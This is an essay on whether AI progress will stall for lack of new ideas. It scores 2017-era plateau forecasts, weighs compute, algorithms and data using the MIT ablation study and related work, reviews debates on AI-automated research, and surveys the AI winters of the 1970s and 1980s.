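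AI software may have been an exception so far. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and concludes that the software has probably improved faster. If so, doubling research effort still more than doubles software performance. But counting researchers may understate the effort, because they also had far more compute for experiments each year, which surely accounts for some of the improvement.

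In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the next big idea might take. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally important successor, so the median estimate is nine more. The rule also gives a 25 percent chance that a successor will arrive within three years, a third of the time so far. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median estimate is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five.

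The rule uses no information about AI, and its answer depends on the start date. Counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s, it would predict that the next advance of that size is about seventy years off. Alexander's other arguments depend less on the dates. He thinks the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, which offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that laboratories which already have enormous data centres could give a new design full-sized training runs almost at once. He says they already have proposals for new designs, but no reason to take the risk while the current ones still improve with scale. If he's right, a slowdown would lead the laboratories to return to those proposals, and the lag would be short because the ideas already exist.

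### Whether AI can supply the ideas

The rate r has so far depended on how many people do research and how good they are at it. AI systems now do some of the research, which could change the answer more than anything in the publication record.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI can already take over the engineering involved in building today's systems. He doesn't claim the same for coming up with creative ideas for new lines of research, but he says people should prepare for models to do that too if scaling continues.

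The engineering is moving quickly. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day worked by a person. The company said its agents could now do well-defined research tasks that would take an experienced person several days. People had already thought of those tasks, so this doesn't show whether the agents would have chosen the right ones themselves.

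Mathematics is a purer test of ideas, since extra staff or bigger budgets alone can't make a proof succeed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes AI's rapid progress in the field. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Patel adds that AI has produced hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to get. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that knew so many fields couldn't connect ideas between them and make discoveries, as they now do in mathematics.

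So AI can have ideas that clever people had missed for decades. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. People had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem and knew what a solution would look like.

Two large tests have tried to measure how well AI chooses what to work on, and the results are poor. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI systems five related papers at a time, told them to propose something new, and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 fields. They turned each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for AI and 0.599 for papers by people, so the AI's ideas were 7.5 percent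 less spread out. This held in every field except mathematics. The AI's ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than later human work citing those papers was (0.410).

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the least varied ideas of the five models, even though the other four were small ones that anybody can download. Using many different models added little variety, because their ideas overlapped.

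In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, asked them for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what people published in 2026. The proposals agreed with the human papers only 18 percent as much as human papers agree with one another. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely took the same concrete approach, and making the group of AI proposers up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. At least four of the six models were small or cheap versions, so stronger ones might do better.

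Whether a proposal matches what people did next is an odd test of its originality. A computer scientist who proposed training networks with many layers by backpropagation in 1985 would have scored badly on it. Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to rate the proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the lowest ratings, which suggests that most of them were weak rather than ahead of their time. But experts once rejected LeCun's work because it used a neural network, so their ratings are less reliable for the original ideas that matter most here.

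Models aren't yet reliable judges of other people's ideas either. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models disagreed with experts about how novel an idea was and rated unsound ideas as sound. They also cite Baig and colleagues (2026), who found that models did worse than experts at comparing ideas. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, which may explain some of the disagreement. But if a model can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones, a laboratory that asks it for thousands still needs people to sort them.

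In the model of arriving ideas, agents that write code and run experiments faster mostly shorten L, which brings forward ideas that people have already had. That gain is large but happens only once. Agents that think of good ideas would raise r, and the gain would continue for as long as they kept doing so. Current evidence is strong that agents can do the first and, outside mathematics, weak that they can do the second. The two overlap somewhat, because a researcher who can test ten ideas in a week instead of one will probably have better ideas the week after.

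### Patel, Erdil and Naam

People disagree about how much this will speed up AI research. Patel changed his mind about it in the autumn of 2026, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He agrees with Ord that AI solves problems better than it poses them, but thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so an AI that works through a long list of conjectures is of limited use to them. An AI laboratory mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, so it would benefit greatly from an AI that could test thousands of recipes.

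His example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper, many researchers had already identified attention as a way to carry information across long passages and to split training among many chips. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If advances happen this way, AI systems that know the whole literature and never get tired should find many of them. Lu and colleagues also think that breakthroughs combine existing ideas, but they worry that the supply of ideas to combine is running low. Both views could be right for a while, since AI may find overlooked combinations even as that supply shrinks.

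One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to score, not improving the score. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that training data has improved mostly through better filtering and better artificial examples, which is work that ordinary machine learning researchers do and that AI could therefore do. His answer is strong for pre-training, where developers want to improve the score itself, but weaker for something like good judgement, because a model can learn to score well on a test without becoming wiser.

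Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is much more doubtful about a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose people's work improves AI by 10 points, and each gain helps to produce a further gain one-fifth as large. The 10 points bring 2 more, which bring 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. The loop adds a quarter to what people achieved and then fades. It would have to be five times as strong for each gain to produce another of the same size. One of Naam's reasons is that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues reported. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

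Patel's best evidence against this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI. This doesn't refute Naam, because a laboratory can work twice as fast as last year while each new advance takes twice as much work. Telling the two positions apart would require evidence of whether, and by how much, the models themselves improve faster as AI does a larger share of the research.

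Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, takes a position between them, which Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of work is 2040. Yet he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control a robot to fold laundry at about human speed.

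None of these people expects AI to stall for lack of ideas. They disagree about whether progress will be fast or explosive, though investors who bought shares expecting 2028 would be disappointed by a forecast of 2040. They could all be mistaken, and people who write about AI for a living aren't a random sample. But the strongest doubters doubt that progress will be explosive, while the argument from old ideas holds only if progress slows.

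It could also fall because people decide that it should. In September 2026, OpenAI described how much research its agents were doing. That same week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who worried that AI was advancing dangerously fast, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

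## Why the plateau feared in 2017 did not arrive

The argument from old ideas is also a forecast. Its main versions date from 2017 and 2018, so there has been time to see how they turned out.

### Scoring the forecasts

Somers gave no date for the plateau he thought possible. His article came out in MIT Technology Review on 29 September 2017, three months after Google's researchers published the transformer. That idea was behind the next several years of progress, though at the time it had been shown to work mainly in translation.

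Eyal Dechter, whose thesis Somers described, made a claim that is easier to check. He found it incredible that people were scared of computers taking their jobs. Computers couldn't replace lawyers, he said, because lawyers "read and talk to people". "We're so far," he added. ChatGPT came out five years later. Lawyers still have work, but no longer because computers can't read and talk to people.

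François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the popular neural network library Keras, made a narrower claim in December 2017. In *Deep Learning, A critical appraisal*, Marcus (2018) quotes him as saying that on problems such as vision and speech, where deep learning had helped most, "we've entered diminishing returns territory". That is quite plausible, since a program that already labels 97 photos in 100 correctly can gain three points at most. But the big gains of the following years came on other tasks, such as writing and programming.

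Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, was blunter. In a May 2018 blog post headed "AI Winter Is Well on Its Way", he argued that deep learning didn't scale nearly as well as people claimed. He also compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually, though nobody can say when. A forecast with no date can't be proved wrong, but a winter did not come in the next few years. An AI winter requires funding to fall sharply, and Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts American investment in AI at $285.88 billion in 2025, after a surge. His reason for expecting a winter was further off than the forecast, because language models went on to improve predictably with scale for years.

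Brooks's table of January 1, 2018, is the only one of these forecasts with proper deadlines. Some of its predictions were easy because their deadline had passed or the event had already happened. He predicted "academic rumblings" about the limits of deep learning by 2017, which was already over, and expected the technical press to report on those limits by 2018, which Somers had already done.

He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall* came close before then, though its headline stopped a little short of declaring the era over. It reported Chollet's view that research progress had been slowing for several years and Marcus's view that this was no surprise. The journalists were mistaken, but his prediction was only about what they would write, so it could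 come true anyway.

Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and in his January 2026 scorecard he counted the prediction as correct. By 2023, people had generally accepted large language models as the next big thing. The key paper, on the transformer, was already out when he made the prediction, but he admitted that he had no idea it would be language models and was "lucky on that date".

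His score is a little generous. Large language models are deep learning models trained with backpropagation, so on a strict reading of his prediction, nobody has yet found the thing beyond deep learning. He still did very well if we read it more loosely. He had watched the field for 42 years and had a sense of how long an idea takes to go from a paper to general excitement, so he could get the timing right without knowing which idea it would be.

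| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somers: progress might plateau | None | No plateau |
| Chollet: diminishing returns in vision and speech | Already happening | Plausible there, but the gains came elsewhere |
| Piekniewski: an AI winter | None | Funding rose |
| Brooks: popular press says deep learning is over | 2020 | Nearly right about the press |
| Brooks: an agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Right on timing, if language models count as "beyond" |

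Brooks's predictions about robots are the best support for the pessimists. He predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of them. He was equally pessimistic about a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, which he thought was hardly any closer than in 2019, when a carmaker and a robot company filmed something like it. He now thinks he was too optimistic, partly because he had expected governments and others to pay for the basic research.

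In a new 2025 forecast, he predicted that academics would produce promising systems that go well beyond today's artificial neurons, whose basic design dates from 1960, but that none would be a clear winner by 2036.

### How far the systems have come

AI has recently improved very quickly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch revised the tier in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points in 14 months.

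The other test, OSWorld, measures whether an AI can operate an ordinary computer, for instance by opening a program and changing a file. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025. People score 72.35 percent.

It is hard to find a plateau in these scores, and models tend to reach the top of a test before they stop improving. Developers know what the popular tests look like and can train their models on similar questions, so higher scores may overstate the gain in general ability. This possible overstatement does little to support the forecast of a plateau, since no amount of such training would have produced these scores in 2017.

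### Compute, algorithms and data

The gains could have come from using more compute, from using it more efficiently, or from training on better data. If nearly all of them came from more compute, the old-ideas camp could say that companies had simply spent more and more on the same method, but its critics would have the better case if a stream of new algorithms produced the gains.

Compute is the easiest to measure, since it depends on how many chips a company used and for how long. Researchers estimate efficiency by working out how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method takes ten days to reach a certain score and the new one takes one day on the same chips, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of ten.

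Anson Ho and colleagues applied this idea in 2024 to hundreds of past language models. They estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In roughly the same period, the compute used in training runs grew about ten-million-fold. Because the two effects multiply, their contributions can be compared by counting factors of ten. Compute contributed seven and algorithms a little over four, so algorithms account for just under 40 percent of the total.

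However, Ho's team reached the 22,000 figure by attributing to "algorithms" all the progress that compute couldn't explain, including progress from better data. The estimate is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. In 2025, another researcher argued that the true figure may be about ten times smaller, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute.

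### Taking the models apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They changed one part of a small modern transformer at a time, such as the rule each unit applies to its total, the way the model keeps track of word order, or the formula that turns gradients into changes in the weights. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed score on text it hadn't seen.

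Most of the improvements individually raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and some barely raised it at all. Together, including the replacement of the older LSTM by the transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Presumably some of them fix the same problem, so adding one after another helps less.

Gundlach's team then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested, including better data. That brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

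In 2017, David Duvenaud, a Toronto researcher, compared this kind of work to building bridges in a conversation with Somers. Somebody's bridge falls down, they add pillars and it stays up, and pillars become "a hot new thing" until somebody tries arches. Somers worried that such tinkering was all that was left. By the MIT numbers, he was right that most of the tinkering since then has been worth little.

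The team found the missing factor by varying the size of the models. They trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, each at a range of sizes. The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the four improvements helped about as much at any size, but the LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the easy target of the first experiments, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017. At those of 2023, they estimated 352 times as much, even against transformers trained wastefully.

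The second change whose benefit grows with scale replaced that wasteful way of using compute. A developer with more compute can use it to train a larger model, to train on more text, or to do some of each. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of it for size. With 100 times the compute, their formula gave a model about 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, so the same increase in compute should go to a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Kaplan's team erred partly because their test models were small. The two recipes perform about equally at small sizes, but the gap widens as compute grows. Researchers call the better recipe Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained with it.

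The table gives the team's estimate for 2023 budgets, with rounded figures. The last column shows how many times efficiency doubled, which is fairer than comparing the multipliers.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| The smaller improvements together | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 |

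Two changes account for 88 percent of the improvement, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate of 22,000. Better data or many small improvements that nobody tested may explain the gap, or the estimates may be inaccurate.

The team extrapolated these figures from curves fitted to runs starting at about 10^16 calculations, extending them to 1.3 × 10^22, roughly a million times as many. A small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one over that distance, and an earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 rather than 3,360. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the difference in slope by 25 percent either way. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

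The smaller improvements may help more than the team found. A forum commenter noted that a volunteer project had added much the same improvements to GPT-2, a model about 40 times as large as the one in the ablation tests, and gained a factor of about ten rather than three. If that comparison is fair, these improvements might help more in larger models. The two set-ups differed, though, so the comparison is only a reason to doubt the team's estimate.

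### Progress without anybody inventing anything

The experiments also showed that measured algorithmic progress can continue without new ideas. Suppose a company builds a bigger transformer every year with the same design, and each year someone compares it with an LSTM. The LSTM falls further behind as the models grow, so the measured efficiency of the company's algorithms rises every year.

Gundlach's team calculated this for transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each word. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year as budgets grow, but measured against an ordinary transformer, the efficiency gain stays at a factor of two every year.

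Some of the rapid "algorithmic progress" may come from one 2017 idea that yields larger gains as companies buy more chips, so it does not prove that new ideas keep arriving.

However, the experiments only cover methods up to 2023. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning came later, so at least one important idea has arrived since the transformer. By one estimate, switching to this training improved models as much as ten times the training compute would have, though such models cost considerably more to run. The switch probably contributed a lot to the jump on FrontierMath, since answers in mathematics are usually either right or wrong.

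### The case that it was mostly data

Beren, a blogger who works in AI, thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress has been better data. His main example is Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It has practically the same design and training set-up as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, yet it is far better. Beren credits its training data, which was larger and, above all, much closer to the tasks people test models on.

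He compares this to the Flynn effect, the steady rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, with a little mathematics. Qwen3's included huge numbers of artificial problems in mathematics and programming, which prepared it for the tests. Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

Beren estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions and model answers, and engineers build copies of websites such as Airbnb where agents can practise. This reminded Beren of the expert systems of the 1980s, programs whose makers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. If models need this much specially made data, he argued, they still lack something basic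 in how they learn, and human-level AI is probably further away than he had thought.

He suggested training old and new model designs on both old and new data to see which change made the difference. Patel and Han published a similar experiment in September 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to the much newer OLMo-2 with data sets from the same years, and found that the data mattered more. The oldest data set held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest draws on the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

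Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. One reason to agree is that their experiment started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. It therefore leaves out the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which the MIT team found to be worth more than everything else put together. The two results fit together well. That switch was a huge gain, and after it, designers' improvements to the transformer were worth less than better data.

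The MIT paper is poor evidence for Beren's case. The forum user who reposted his essay at first thought the paper supported it, but one of the paper's co-authors replied that the team had never claimed that data filled the gap in their totals. They had measured how well models predict text, and a model may improve greatly at useful tasks while predicting random web text only slightly better. The co-author thought that many specific changes had produced many specific new abilities, which are hard to add up in the same units. The user then corrected the post.

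Other readers accepted Beren's account but not his pessimism. One thought that progress from data "still counts". Another described the companies as repeatedly finding valuable skills that models lack, building practice material for those skills, and including it in the next training run. That process could go on until AI had automated most jobs, even if each model learned far less efficiently than a person. It needs money and specialists' time but very little new theory.

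Somers saw the need for 40 million hot dog pictures as a weakness of the method. It was, but companies proved willing to pay for the equivalent data in one subject after another. The argument from old ideas did not account for this spending, which had nothing to do with the age of backpropagation.

### An idea that needs the chips

The history of the transformer doesn't fully support either side. Without the transformer, companies would have needed about 352 times as much compute to match the models of 2023 with LSTMs. Compute budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so the chatbots of 2023 would have arrived roughly four years later, in 2027. Even that is optimistic, since investors paid for the extra chips largely because the models were getting good.

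If the transformer had appeared on schedule but budgets had stayed at their 2017 level, companies in 2023 would have had several thousand times less compute than they did, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have been 77 rather than 352. It would have been an excellent translation program, known mainly to translators.

The old-ideas camp was wrong to judge AI's prospects by whether backpropagation was exhausted, because a new design made the same training procedure far more productive. But its critics are too quick to assume that a healthy supply of new ideas is enough. Dozens of published improvements to the transformer added up to very little, and the most important idea brought only about an eightfold gain until somebody spent a fortune on it.

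Ideas whose benefit grows with scale are hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an improvement may look unremarkable in a small test, and that some could even make a small model worse. Sutskever hopes that researchers now have enough compute to try out most ideas, but that may not hold for ideas of this kind. Limits on compute would then slow progress both by reducing what companies gain from the ideas they have and by keeping them from recognising some good ones.

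It also means that the gains went mainly to developers with large computing budgets. For tiny training runs of around 10^16 calculations, the MIT team estimates that a decade of better algorithms made training only about 20 times more efficient. Chips improved about 32 times in the same period if they kept to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years. A hobbyist training at that scale could reasonably have concluded that research had stalled.

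### Is scaling running out now?

If ideas like the transformer depend on compute, there is a new reason to worry about a plateau. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member 2026 panel, which published its report on 10 November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that scaling is now "running into data and compute constraints".

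Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that new high-quality data is getting scarce and that the compute for the leading models costs too much. The study's panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel was less pessimistic than the headline. It did not forecast a halt, and wrote that these limits were shifting the frontier towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the computation a model does while answering a question. Its last finding is that few people five years ago predicted where AI would be now, and that the next five years should be as surprising if the pace holds. It also wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anybody read it.

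The move to reasoning doesn't remove the need for compute, either. A model that spends an hour on a problem uses far more compute than one that answers at once, and companies pay for it every time a customer asks a hard question. Unlike training costs, which are fixed in advance, these costs grow with use.

The evidence against a shortage of data is fairly good. Beren's readers pointed out that developers had in a sense run out of ordinary web text some time ago and kept making progress by producing better data themselves. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. The author looked hard for a data shortage severe enough to prevent AI progress from accelerating and didn't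 find one, but accepts that data limits will slow progress. Progress could still be very fast, so this only partly contradicts the panel.

The MIT experiments cast some doubt on the panel's hopes for smarter algorithms and smaller models, because ten years of better algorithms did surprisingly little for small models. Better data is probably the way to improve them, since Qwen3 improved on Llama 2 without a new design. Some of the panel's "smaller models" may turn out to be old designs trained on better data.

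Compute is the more serious constraint, because it can't grow fivefold a year for long without exhausting the capacity of the world's chip factories or the patience of the people funding it. The forum user who reposted Beren's essay expected the squeeze between 2028 and 2031, when companies would need new chip factories and would also run out of data. Unlike Somers's forecast, this one has a deadline. It would fail if AI systems found another change as valuable as the transformer before then, or if the companies kept raising enough money.

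## Did earlier AI booms end for want of ideas?

AI has gone from boom to bust at least once, and twice by the usual count. If the field's success depends on its supply of ideas, researchers should have been running short of ideas before each bust.

### The 1970s: Lighthill and the American cuts

The founders of AI promised a great deal. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Herbert Simon, a co-creator of Logic Theorist, predicting in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. By 1972 robots were stacking coloured blocks on table tops, which was far short of these predictions.

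Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, was getting more and more requests for AI money. It asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on it. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history of the affair, records that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into three parts. The first was automation, such as recognising printed letters, and the second was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. Both had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. The third, which Lighthill called a bridge between the other two, was building machines that imitated human abilities for their own sake, such as block-stacking robots and chess programs. He thought progress there had been much worse, and he doubted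 whether AI was a single subject.

His main technical complaint was about the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of the problem. A program with ten options at every step has 100 two-step plans to consider and 10 billion ten-step plans. A computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further ahead. Programs avoided this only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, as chemists did for Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules. This is close to a claim that AI had run out of ideas, since its general methods didn't extend to real problems and faster computers wouldn't fix that.

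John McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, replied that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed". McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had found many ways to reduce it. But he admitted that some inventors of all-purpose problem-solvers had published predictions that turned out wrong, and he called AI "only moderately successful". (He had also bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978, and he lost.)

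It isn't clear that the argument over ideas caused the British cuts. Agar found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the council was worried about costs. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Whatever the motive, British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the computer scientist James Hendler thought the effect spread like a "bow-wave" and led to cuts across Europe.

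In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. During the Vietnam War, Congress passed laws in 1969 and 1973 that restricted the military to funding research with direct military use. These laws applied to every science and had nothing to do with whether AI was short of ideas. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute badly. But in the first years after the 1969 law, its funding for the three leading universities "did not cease or even diminish much". The universities mainly had to write more progress reports.

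DARPA's speech programme is a better test, because the agency ended it over its results. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year for five years on developing programs to understand connected speech, with another five years planned. The best program, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, roughly met the goals. But nobody had agreed beforehand on how to test the programs, and some of the agency's managers judged the effort a failure. DARPA never funded the second five years.

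Yet when DARPA gave up on speech recognition in the 1970s, it had already funded the idea that eventually worked. Computers were still too slow to make it practical. James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, ignored grammar and meaning and used a statistical method called a hidden Markov model to estimate which words had most probably produced a string of sounds. When Baker and his wife Janet took the approach to IBM in 1975, a mainframe needed about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1997 the Bakers' own company began selling a program that typed ordinary continuous speech.

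### Was there a first winter?

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter at all. He notes that SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978, at the end of what were supposedly the worst years. The parent society grew by less than 50 percent from 1969 to 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print.

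Haigh suspects that the squeeze hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. He thinks the familiar dates of 1974 to 1980 come more from online summaries, such as Wikipedia's, than from historical research.

Joining a society costs little, so his figures measure interest and can't show that funding held up. But an AI winter requires both interest and funding to fall sharply, and interest clearly rose. The 1970s look more like a real slump in Britain and a funding squeeze at certain American laboratories than a general AI winter.

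### The late 1980s: expert systems and Lisp machines

Haigh has no such doubts about the next bust. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes it as the start of a two-decade slump. The preceding boom was built on expert systems. To make one, a "knowledge engineer" might ask a doctor how she diagnosed blood infections, write her answers as rules, test the program, and go back to her whenever it got a case wrong. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into complete parts lists. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

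Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan, which had started a ten-year plan for intelligent computers. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) puts Japan's spending at more than $1.3 billion. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, with $1 billion over ten years, to build an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles.

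The same year, an American industrial consortium began backing Cyc, an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, estimated that the work would take 2,000 years of human effort. Haigh says that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures sound more like the whole consortium's, since the federal government spent only $57 million on AI outside Strategic Computing in 1984.

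Then companies found that expert systems were expensive to maintain. Whenever products or practices changed, somebody had to rewrite the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. Firms that had bought software to replace experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of these specialists had driven up their wages.

Programmers wrote many AI systems in Lisp, a language McCarthy had designed, and start-ups sold costly workstations built to run it. That business failed because ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that customers stopped needing the special ones. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse to 1987. The same progress in chips eventually made neural networks possible, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out that cheap computers helped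 the researchers working on them.

Strategic Computing is the best historical evidence that ideas matter. According to Haigh, the programme assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but most of the rest disappointed, and DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987. Faster computers couldn't help expert systems much because they didn't supply missing rules. Transformers, by contrast, learn more when developers give them more data and compute.

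When the 1980s AI boom ended, the market crashed before research money became scarce. The National Research Council puts federal spending on AI research at $106 million in 1984, $252 million in 1986 and $274 million in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine business collapsed. Three-quarters of the increase went to applied work, which mostly meant using ideas researchers already had. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell later, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

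Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, blamed the winter on several causes that coincided, which fits the evidence better than any single cause. Expert systems cost too much to maintain, cheap computers undercut the Lisp machines, and the military projects missed their targets. Haigh adds the budget cuts of the Reagan years. Of these causes, only the missed targets look much like a shortage of ideas.

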